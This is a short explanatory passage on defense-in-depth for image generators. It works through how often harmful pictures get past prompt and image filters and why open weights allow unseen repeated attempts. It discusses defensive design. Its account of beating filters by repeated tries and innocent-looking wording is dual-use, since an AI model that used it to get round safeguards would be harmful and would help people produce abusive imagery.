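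Combining safeguards can help enormously. Suppose a generator produces a harmful picture for 18% of adversarial prompts, a check on prompts blocks 80% of them, and a check on pictures catches 90% of the harmful ones that remain. If the errors are unrelated, the share of attempts that succeed is

$$0.18\times0.20\times0.10=0.36\%$$

In practice the errors will often be related. A prompt worded to look innocent may produce a picture that looks innocent to the same classifier. Even at 0.36%, someone who tries 300 times has about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

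But a hosted service can react to those attempts. If it suspended users at their first blocked request, they would have only about a 0.4% chance of getting a harmful picture first. Newsroom America reports that when someone tries to find child abuse material through ChatGPT, OpenAI now removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to closure or a report to the authorities. A determined offender can open new accounts, but that takes effort and leaves traces.

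Someone who has downloaded the weights can make 300 attempts overnight without anyone seeing them. Only changes to the model itself, whether from cleaner data, concept removal or human feedback, can still help against that person, and those changes have to withstand any later fine-tuning.
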